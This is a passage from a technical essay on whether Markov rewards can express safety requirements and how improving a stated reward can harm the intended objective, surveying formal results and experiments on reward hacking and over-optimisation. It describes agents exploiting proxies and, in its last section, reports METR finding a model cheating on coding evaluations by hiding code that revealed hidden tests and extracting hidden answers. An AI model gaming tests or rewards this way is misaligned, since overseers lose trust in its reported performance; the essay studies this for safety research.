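When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave the utility of the whole history, so every goal that meets the four conditions has a matching reward. Since the conditions look like ordinary consistency requirements, anyone who argues that a reward cannot express some sensible goal has to explain which condition that goal would break.

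This reward can depend on the entire history, whereas the algorithms in earlier sections use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward exactly when it also meets a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. This condition requires that, for every possible first step t, there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that taking t first multiplies the strength of every preference about what follows by γ(t). A first step can therefore weaken a preference about the future but not reverse it.

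The theorem assumes that goals are preferences between histories and do not refer to the environment that produced them. It also lets the discount vary from step to step, while the improvement bounds require a fixed discount.

### Rankings that no Markov reward matches

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies and a fixed discount.

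One of their counterexamples translates into a small safety problem. A maintenance robot visits two pumps in turn and leaves each one on or off. If both are on, a pipe bursts, and if both are off, the building has no water, so exactly one must run. The state records only which pump the robot is at. A Markov reward assigns a number to each choice at each pump, and a policy's return is the sum of two of these numbers. Therefore

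J(on, off) + J(off, on) = J(on, on) + J(off, off)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. The two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, because it only rescales the numbers for the second pump.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. Real safety requirements are not random sets, so these results don't show how often designers will face this problem. For a finite environment with known transition probabilities, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

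Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rankings of policies that combine several reward signals. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of the signals also does. A Markov reward therefore cannot express rankings that put one signal strictly before another, judge a policy by its worst signal, or maximise one signal while keeping another above a threshold. There are exceptions in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. The theorem assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount stay fixed.

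Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. If the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist. Monotonic improvement needs more than that, since the agent follows many suboptimal policies.

### "No gain justifies any added harm"

Suppose the delivery robot starts on a detour that is as empty as the corridor but slower, so a delivery earns only 0.5. Under this requirement, the corridor is better than the detour, and the detour is better than any policy that ever uses the lobby. Continuity would require some mixture of corridor and lobby to be as good as the detour. No mixture is, because it is better than the detour if it includes no lobby trips and worse if it includes any.

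A larger penalty can only approximate the requirement. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, a lobby trip earns −98 on average. A policy that takes the lobby once in 1,000 deliveries and the corridor otherwise still earns about 0.90, well above the detour, so monotonic improvement would allow the robot to switch from the detour to that policy. Raising the penalty to a million reduces the permitted share of lobby trips but not to zero. Enlarging the state does not help either, because the robot makes only one decision and has nothing to remember.

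Designers can express the requirement as a lexicographic ranking, which compares policies by harm first and uses benefit only to break ties. Skalse and Abate cite a learning algorithm for such rankings, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents an axiomatic framework for them. But sampled data can't establish that two policies cause exactly the same harm. For example, after 300 deliveries without a collision, a collision rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

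A defender of continuity can reply that nobody really wants this ranking, because a robot that followed it would give up every delivery to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a collision. On this view, the requirement is shorthand for a very large but finite penalty for harm, which a reward can express.

### "Keep the chance of disaster under one in a thousand"

If a run incurs a cost of 1 when a disaster first happens and no other cost, its expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a disaster. Requiring that probability to be at most 0.001 is therefore a constraint on expected cost with the same limit.

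Limits like the robot's collision limit of 0.02 violate independence. Taking the lobby on 20% of deliveries is better than taking it on 30%, because only the 20% policy meets the limit. Mixing each policy equally with "always corridor" lowers the lobby shares to 10% and 15%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the preference reverses because the 15% policy earns more. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

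The limit breaks continuity too. Taking the lobby on 20% of deliveries is better than "always corridor", which is better than "always lobby". But mixing even a few more lobby trips into the 20% policy breaks the limit, so no mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as "always corridor". (Bowling and colleagues' own continuity example compares the best option with a mixture of the other two, which is not the comparison that their axiom makes.)

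No penalty reproduces this ranking. A large enough penalty can still keep the agent within the limit, as it did for the robot's collisions, but it also rules out some policies that meet the limit.

Some disasters build up over time, such as more than five collisions in a shift of 100 deliveries. A state that records only the robot's position does not show whether a collision is the first or the sixth. If designers add a collision counter to the state, either a penalty or a constraint can apply to the sixth collision.

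The same repair works for many attitudes to risk. Suppose a run has two steps that each earn 0 or 1, and the designers value a total at its square root. The second point should then add only 0.41, but a Markov reward that does not depend on the total gives it the same value as the first. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk therefore holds only if the state includes the running total. The reward for each step can then be the increase in the square root of the total.

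A penalty on variance is harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the score is the average total minus three times its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, which requires the agent to remember it. The total is then always 1, so the score is 1. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.

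Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and suggest enlarging the state. This makes the right policy optimal under some reward, but it doesn't reproduce the ranking. A certain total of 2 scores 2, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and a coin toss between them scores 0.75. Exchanging a certain 1 for an even chance of 1 or 2 therefore lowers the score, even though 2 ranks above 1. Independence forbids this whatever the state contains.

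### "Never enter B after A"

Suppose a robot must never enter the kitchen after visiting a chemical laboratory. Its orders send it first to either the laboratory or the mail room, and it then reaches a hall from which it can go to the kitchen or return to its depot. The kitchen is the better choice if it went to the mail room, but the depot is better if it went to the laboratory. Because the first step can reverse the preference between the kitchen and the depot, γ(t) would have to be negative.

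If the state records only the robot's position, a penalty for entering the kitchen applies whichever of the two rooms the robot visited before. A large enough penalty would keep the kitchen clean but also stop harmless deliveries there. A separate constraint has the same problem, because its cost function can't distinguish the two histories either.

Both methods work if the state also records whether the robot has visited the laboratory. The policy must receive this information as input, or it will behave the same way after either room. If "never" means zero probability, a finite penalty still fails because of continuity, and the designers need a constraint with a limit of zero.

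Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suggests writing a ban on certain states as a constraint with both the discount and the limit set to zero. Read literally, a zero discount would count only the first step. Any positive discount works if the limit stays at zero, because the robot then meets the constraint only if it never enters a forbidden state.

Other formalisms have memory built in. A reward machine adds a small automaton that tracks relevant past events, and temporal logic states rules about the order of events directly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies that both can express but Markov rewards cannot. With deterministic policies and environments, however, temporal logic can only sort policies into two classes, so it can separate safe policies from unsafe ones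 but cannot also rank the safe ones by benefit.

Adding ten independent yes-or-no facts to the state multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024, and the agent needs data about each state. Some sufficient penalties, such as the one from Miller and colleagues, also grow with the number of states.

### "Do not be able to cause X"

Designers may want a robot that never even becomes able to open a chemical store. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal, because meeting them depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. They argue that avoiding risky states may be more robust than avoiding only unsafe ones, since a simulator's flaws can make unsafe states look harder to reach from risky ones than they are.

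In each of two buildings, the robot can carry a key that opens the mail room and speeds up its deliveries. In one building, the key also opens the chemical store. A robot that uses the key only on the mail room produces the same history in both buildings, so every Markov reward gives it the same return in both. The same is true of a robot that leaves the key behind. The designers want the robot to leave the key behind only in the building where it opens the chemical store, but any single reward ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings.

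Skalse and Abate prove that, in any known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal requirement (one stated in terms of what is possible) does. No single reward does so in all environments, unless the requirement does not actually depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues prove that even some ordinary tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

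A larger penalty for opening the store has no effect on a robot that has the key but never uses it. If the state records whether the robot has the key, designers can penalise carrying it, but they have to know what the key opens. They need the same knowledge to write a separate constraint. In a large environment, they would have to list every state that gives the agent a dangerous ability, which amounts to building the model of the environment that reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary.

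Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm that would instead learn what could happen. While learning its main task, the agent also estimates a value for each state, which is higher the sooner the agent could cause X from there if it tried. The algorithm subtracts this value from the reward. If the value is discounted by a factor of 0.7 per step and X can happen only once, the penalty is 1 in a state one step from X, 0.7 two steps away and about 0.04 ten steps away.

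They have not implemented or tested the method, and it does not suit learning on a real machine. As in the method of Honari and colleagues, the reward changes as the estimates improve, which breaks the induction behind monotonic improvement. The estimates also converge only if the agent keeps exploring, which would include actions that cause X.

### Whether the reward or the state is at fault

| Requirement | Condition it breaks | Larger penalty | Enlarged state | Separate constraint |
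|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain justifies any added harm | Continuity | Approximates it | Does not help | Works if harm takes strict priority |
| Chance of disaster under 0.001 | Independence and continuity | Can enforce it, but also excludes some safe policies | Needed if the disaster builds up over time | Works |
| Never enter B after A | Temporal γ-indifference | Works only by discouraging B altogether | Works, up to a small probability | Works with an enlarged state |
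| Never be able to cause X | The assumption that goals concern only histories | Does not help | Works in a known environment | Works if the cost measures ability |

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can attribute the problems with the A and B rule and with the pumps to the state description. If the state at the second pump includes the setting of the first, a Markov reward can penalise a burst pipe directly. But as Abel and colleagues point out, a reward that depends on the whole history is a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. Designers therefore have to choose which facts to keep in the state, and they may omit one that a safety rule depends on.

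A single reward cannot in general express a limit on expected harm, even when the state is complete. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, whose average must not be negative. An agent that starts on the right has no choice to make and earns 1 under both. Ignoring later steps, an agent that starts on the left 60% of the time may move right in up to two-thirds of those runs. If it starts there 80% of the time, it may move right in only a quarter of them. The best action on the left therefore depends on what happens in runs that start on the right. This could not happen with a single reward, because one policy would then be best for every distribution of starting states.

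Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints. He still recommends prioritizing methods for a single reward, because algorithms for constrained problems can reuse them while adjusting the weights. The two camps do not dispute the technical point. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) also shows that a class of goals that includes constrained problems cannot be formulated as a fixed Markov reward. Satinder Singh co-wrote both that paper and *Reward is enough*.

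Vamplew and colleagues dispute the claim that a single reward is the general case. They argue that a single reward is a special case of a reward with several components, so methods for several components are more general. They also point out that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose the robot had a side passage with a delivery value of 1.3 and a collision probability of 0.05. The side passage would beat the corridor only for penalties below 6 and the lobby only for penalties above 14, so the robot would not choose it at any penalty. This objection is weaker if policies can be random. Choosing between the corridor and the lobby by coin toss gives the same collision probability and a higher delivery value, 1.5, so the robot has no reason to use the side passage.

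They add that animals have separate systems for things like pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. This may be a good reason to build artificial agents similarly, but it doesn't settle which requirements a single reward can express.

The remaining disagreement is about whether safety requirements should obey the axioms. A defender of the axioms can argue that it makes no sense to accept a disaster probability of 0.00099 but reject 0.00101 however large the benefit, so a consistent designer would instead assign disasters a penalty and weigh it against the benefit. But people who disagree about the size of the penalty can still agree on a fixed limit, and an inspector can check whether a system meets that limit without knowing how much a delivery is worth.

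### How much of the ranking the safety argument needs

These theorems require a reward that reproduces a whole ranking of policies, or at least separates all acceptable policies from all unacceptable ones. The premise that danger lowers the return requires only that every unsafe policy score below the initial policy, and some safe policies may score below it too.

Suppose the maintenance robot starts with the first pump on and the second off. The designers give a reward of 1 for each of these two choices and 0 for their opposites. The starting policy earns 2, each unsafe policy earns 1, and the other safe policy earns 0. The premise holds, even though no Markov reward expresses the requirement.

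The robot also has nothing left to learn, because its starting policy is already optimal under this reward. Designers can write such a reward for any deterministic starting policy, and the resulting agent is perfectly safe but never improves. The practical question is how much improvement a reward can allow before unsafe policies score as high as the starting policy.

For some starting policies, no Markov reward works. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which pump to run, and remembers the result until it has set both. This policy is safe, and it turns each pump on half the time and off half the time. So would a robot that tossed a coin between "both on" and "both off", which are both unsafe. Every Markov reward on the original state therefore gives the safe policy the average return of the two unsafe ones, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the safe policy.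 In general, the premise fails for every Markov reward if the starting policy takes each action in each state as often as some mixture of unsafe policies does.

Recording the first pump's setting in the state solves this, just as recording the laboratory visit solves the kitchen problem. The improvement bounds apply unchanged to the enlarged problem. A large enough penalty makes the premise true for the cap on disasters if the first policy is strictly within the cap. Designers usually have to accept a small cap instead of zero for the rule that no gain justifies added harm, unless the first policy is already the best harmless one.

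Designers can't verify the premise for the rule about abilities unless they know what each state makes possible. If they don't know that the key opens the chemical store, an update that makes the robot carry the key can raise the return by speeding up deliveries. The no-worsening guarantee then holds at every step, even though the robot gains the ability the designers wanted to rule out.

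## When improving the stated reward harms the intended objective

A guarantee of monotonic improvement covers only the stated reward. It extends to the intended objective if no update that maintains or raises the return on the stated reward can worsen performance on the intended objective. Researchers often call the stated reward a proxy and the intended objective the true reward, and use the term reward hacking when an agent improves on the proxy at the expense of the true reward. Most of the theory treats the intended objective as another reward function, although some safety requirements cannot be expressed as one.

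### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J for the return on the stated reward, as before, and J_int for the return on the intended objective. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J(π′) > J(π) and J_int(π′) < J_int(π)

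Skalse and colleagues call a pair of stated and intended rewards hackable if the set of policies under consideration contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the stated return but lowers the intended return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. The definition makes no assumption about the path an algorithm takes. Skalse and colleagues point out that counting only sequences of policies that steadily raise the stated return would not change which pairs are hackable, because π followed by π′ is already such a sequence. Every hackable pair therefore allows an update that satisfies the no-worsening guarantee but lowers the intended return.

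In their example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the stated reward counts only the attic, the pair of stated and intended rewards is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. The pair is unhackable if the stated reward also counts the bedroom, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

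A stated reward that ignores differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the most valuable room is then worth more than the other two together.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

Omitting the kitchen from the stated reward is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, earns a stated return of 0.5, while a policy that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0. The attic policy has the higher stated return but gives the owner an average of half a clean room per day, compared with one full room under the kitchen policy.

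Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a change of policy can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under another, unless the two rewards rank every policy in the same order (equivalent rewards) or one of them gives every policy the same return (a trivial reward). They call a pair of rewards unhackable if this cannot happen. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

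The proof represents each policy by its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward function has a direction in the space of visit counts in which the return rises fastest. Suppose the stated return rises fastest to the north and the intended return to the north-east. A step to the west-north-west then goes slightly north, which raises the stated return, and away from the north-east, which lowers the intended one. Such a step exists unless the two directions coincide or one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to a random policy can move its visit counts in every direction available in the environment, so a real change of policy can produce the harmful step.

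The argument applies to any set of policies that contains a small region with room to move in every direction. Skalse and colleagues apply it to nearly deterministic policies and to policies whose stated return is within a fixed distance of the best possible. The second result bears directly on monotonic improvement, which confines the agent to policies whose stated return is at least that of its initial policy. Unless the initial policy is already optimal, the theorem covers this set. If the stated reward and the intended objective are not equivalent and neither is trivial, the set contains a change of policy that raises one return and lowers the other.

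Still, a hackable pair of rewards need not lead to harm. In the building with the express route, any two different collision penalties make a hackable pair. With a stated penalty of 200 and an intended penalty of 250, taking the express route on 10% of deliveries has a higher stated return than taking the lobby on 13.8%, but a lower intended return. A robot that starts in the corridor and never lowers its stated return will not adopt either policy, because both have a far lower stated return than the corridor. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They are less worried about policies with a low stated return and a high intended one, which an agent would rarely encounter, and they suggest that later work weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to reach it.

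### Smaller sets of policies, and ties

If there are finitely many policies and at least two have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended objective. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the intended objective towards a reward that reverses one of its comparisons. A comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, the changed reward still agrees with the intended objective on every other comparison, and the tie itself does not contradict it.

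*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) proves that its reward is unhackable over a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under that reward. This protects someone who replaces the reference policy with the optimal one in a single step. It does not cover the policies that a learning algorithm passes through on the way. Those are usually stochastic, so the theorem about stochastic policies still applies to them.

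Even if the stated and intended rewards form an unhackable pair, monotonic improvement may not protect the intended objective. The definition of unhackability concerns updates that strictly raise the stated return, but J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) also permits updates that leave it unchanged. For example, if the stated reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a household robot that cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen can stop cleaning the kitchen without changing its stated return, even though the owner wants all three rooms clean.

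The delivery robot's drift into the lobby at w = 10 is another case. That reward is trivial, so it forms an unhackable pair with every intended objective, and the drift is still harmful. For the guarantee to carry over, every pair of policies must satisfy

if J(π′) ≥ J(π), then J_int(π′) ≥ J_int(π)

Policies that tie on the stated reward must therefore also tie on the intended objective. The reverse need not hold, because a stated reward can safely assign different values to policies that the designers consider equally good.

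### A robot with the wrong penalty

Suppose the delivery robot's stated reward subtracts w = 5 for each collision, but the designers would have chosen w = 20 had they thought harder about the injuries. If the robot can take only the corridor or the lobby, and takes the lobby with probability p, the stated return is 1 + 0.5p and the intended return is 1 − p. Raising p by 0.01 increases the stated return by 0.005 and reduces the intended return by 0.01.

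| p | Stated return (w = 5) | Intended return (w = 20) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

An algorithm with a perfect guarantee moves down this table and never back up. If each update changes p by 0.01, the robot reaches the designers' collision limit after 20 updates and exceeds it on the 21st. Each one-point gain in stated return lowers the intended return by two points, but an engineer who watches only the stated return sees steady progress.

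In this building, the guarantee makes matters worse, because an algorithm without it would sometimes lower the stated return by accident, and each time this would send the robot back towards the corridor.

### Four causes of divergence

In this example, the stated reward measures the right things but gives one of them the wrong weight. Designers can also leave a harm out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies rewards that depend on only some of the features that matter. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimising such a reward can push the intended return arbitrarily low if each further increase in a good brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others.

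For example, suppose a robot spends a share x of its shift on deliveries and the rest on mopping up spills. The designers value this at log x + log(1 − x), but the stated reward is only log x. If x rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the intended return improves from −1.83 to −1.39, because the robot had been delivering too little. If x rises further to 0.99, the intended return falls to −4.62, and it keeps falling without limit as x approaches 1. The stated return rises throughout, because it omits mopping, which competes with deliveries for the robot's time.

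A third cause is a measurement that the agent can influence. Suppose the robot's only collision sensor is on its front bumper. If the robot reverses through the lobby, it records no collisions and earns the full reward of 2, even though the people behind it are no safer. Raising w does nothing, because w is multiplied by a recorded collision rate of zero. A sensor that missed half of all collisions at random would be less dangerous, because the robot could not control which collisions went unrecorded.

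The last cause affects learned reward models, such as those in RLHF. A reward model may be accurate on the behaviour in its training data and wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. Optimisation then moves the policy towards behaviour that the model scores highly, even where the score is wrong.

### Experiments with hand-written rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured their performance on the intended one. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the neural network's size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

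| Flaw in the stated reward | Rewards tested | Intended return fell | With a sudden change of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A measurement limited to one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Their categories do not exactly match the four causes. For example, they classify the epidemic reward that left out political costs as a different measure of the same goal, though it is also a case of omission.

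In one traffic task, the intended objective was a short average commute, and the stated reward was a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway from a ramp, which briefly slowed the other cars. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered the one on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became longer.

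A designer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends cannot catch every case of reward hacking. But larger networks did not always do worse on the intended objective. One Atari reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both survived longer and scored more points, the intended objective. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

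Most of these comparisons are between separately trained agents, so they do not show the effect of successive updates. In one experiment that did vary the length of training, an Atari agent's intended return at first rose with its stated return, then fell as training continued.

### Why the intended return can rise before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The visit counts of all possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in it. If the stated and intended rewards point less than 90° apart and the agent starts inside the solid, moving in the direction of the stated reward raises both returns. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid, where the probability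 of some action has fallen to zero. It then has to move along the face, which may lower the intended return.

The delivery robot shows the effect if the express route is open, the stated penalty is 20 and the intended penalty is 50. Suppose the robot starts by choosing each of the three routes a third of the time. The stated return rises fastest if the robot replaces lobby trips with express trips and keeps the same share of corridor trips. Once it has stopped using the lobby, it can raise the stated return further only by replacing corridor trips with express trips.

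| Policy | Stated return (w = 20) | Intended return (w = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Each route a third of the time | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| Corridor a third, express two-thirds | 1.67 | −1.33 |
| Always express | 2.00 | −2.50 |

The intended return rises at first because, at a penalty of 50, the lobby is even worse than the express route. It then falls because the corridor is much better than both. The stated return rises throughout, so the decline would not show up as a setback in training.

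Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a stated reward first raises and then lowers the intended return. They used small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random, created ten stated rewards at increasing distances from the intended one, and trained policies with increasing amounts of optimisation. Across 30,400 data points, the intended return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often rewards written by designers will fail. A fall was less likely when the angle between the stated and intended rewards was smaller.

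The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule compares the gain in stated return per unit of distance moved, measured in visit counts, with the steepest gain possible. It stops before the first step for which

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain

A step at an angle φ to the stated reward achieves a fraction cos φ of the steepest gain. If φ + θ exceeds 90°, an intended objective on the far side of the stated one would lose from the step, and this happens exactly when cos φ is below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

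For the robot, the gain per unit of distance is 1.41 until it gives up the lobby and 0.71 afterwards. The angle between the two rewards is about 83°, which gives a threshold of 1.40, so the rule stops the robot at the turn, where its intended return is highest. The rule can also stop too early. If designers knew only that the angle was at most 40°, and the intended penalty was really 25, the rule would stop the robot at the same point, even though continuing would raise the intended return from 1.17 to 1.25.

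In the experiments, the rule prevented a fall in every case, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It requires a correct upper limit on θ, which designers can set only if they know something about the intended objective from another source. If the true angle is larger than that limit, the rule may offer no protection. The rule also ends training while the stated return could still rise, which loses part of the benefit that monotonic improvement is meant to provide.

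### Over-optimising a learned reward

Most of the quantitative evidence on learned rewards comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold model's score for the results first rose and then fell.

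They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when d is e ≈ 2.7 times as large, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the model is worse than it was before training, by the gold model's judgement, even though its proxy score may never have fallen.

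Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about as much, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty on the KL divergence, similar to the penalties in the improvement bounds. It raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. A penalty on distance keeps the estimate of the stated return reliable but does not correct the reward.

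Some newer methods train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. In place of the gold score, it used the rate at which a model's answers won comparisons judged by GPT-4. The same formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, which models easily exploit, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

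*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the theory. It derives an upper limit on the true reward achievable with a given amount of optimisation, and proves that a constructed procedure reaches that limit. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the feedback, and the proxies started from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The paper's law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results across model sizes, noise levels and two optimisation methods.

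Such regularities could help engineers decide when to stop training, but only if they can measure something closer to the intended objective than the proxy. In these experiments, the gold model measures the intended objective perfectly by construction. In practice, a gold model would have its own errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough could exploit those too.

### Success criteria that reward luck

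Many developers improve language models by collecting responses, keeping the successful ones and training the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the exact form of this method never lowers the probability of success. The guarantee resembles monotonic improvement, and it also depends on how success is defined.

When a trial produces a score rather than a success or failure, practitioners often count it as successful if the score exceeds a threshold. Russo shows that, in any state, the expected advantage of the new policy's choices, relative to what a faithful criterion would achieve, is then the product of two factors. The first is how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions than the faithful criterion does. The second is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the threshold and under the real objective.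 A sharper criterion can therefore speed up improvement, but the update does harm if the correlation is negative.

His example has 100 slot machines, which the agent first plays equally often. One pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The others average 0.5, with payouts mostly near 0 or 1. The figures below are for a simplified version in which these 99 machines are identical and their payout distribution has the middle shape of those he uses. With a success threshold of 0.8, the good machine succeeds 92% of the time and the others 30%. Imitating the successes raises the average payout from 0.504 to about 0.512, more than the 0.507 that a faithful criterion would give. With a threshold of 0.99, the good machine succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the others 6.4%. The update then makes the agent play the good machine less often, so the average payout falls to 0.501, even though the success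 rate rises slightly, from 6.33% to 6.37%.

### A rising safety score

Improving the stated reward can harm the intended objective even when that reward measures safety. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) studies agents that always take their most likely action once deployed. An agent counts as safe if this action is safe in every state where some action is dangerous. An algorithm cannot gradually improve an all-or-nothing condition, so the paper scores each state by the total probability of its safe actions.

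They show that the score can rise while the agent becomes unsafe. In their example, two actions are safe and one is unsafe:

| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Safety score | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| After the update | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

The update moves probability between the two safe actions, so the unsafe action is now more likely than either of them. If the agent sampled its actions from these probabilities, the update would make it slightly safer. The harm comes from training the agent on one measure and deploying it under a rule that the measure does not describe. This is a constructed counterexample, and the paper does not report how often the problem occurs in training.

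Improving the stated reward cannot cause this harm in a state where the score, the total probability of the two safe actions, is above 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/3. An agent therefore stays safe if it starts above 2/3 in every such state and never falls below its starting score in any of them. This is the original safety argument with a premise that designers can prove.

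Anisimov and colleagues enforce the threshold directly. They compute a range of network weights within which the agent is certain to stay safe, and keep every update inside that range. They trained agents in a small grid world with holes in the ice, then retrained them on a version with the holes moved. Ordinary retraining reached the best possible return on the new version, but only 10% of runs on the original version remained safe. With the restricted weights, the return was equally high and every run on the original was safe. The method requires someone to label every dangerous action in every state, so it protects only against harms the designers have identified.

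### When cheating counts as success

Recent language models also exploit carefully designed measurements. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

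METR found more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

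| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but one scoring decision changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. These are evaluation scores, and the post does not establish what in training led the model to cheat. But if a training reward counted every passed test as a success, an update that made the model better at finding the hidden answers would satisfy the no-worsening guarantee just as an update that made it better at programming would.

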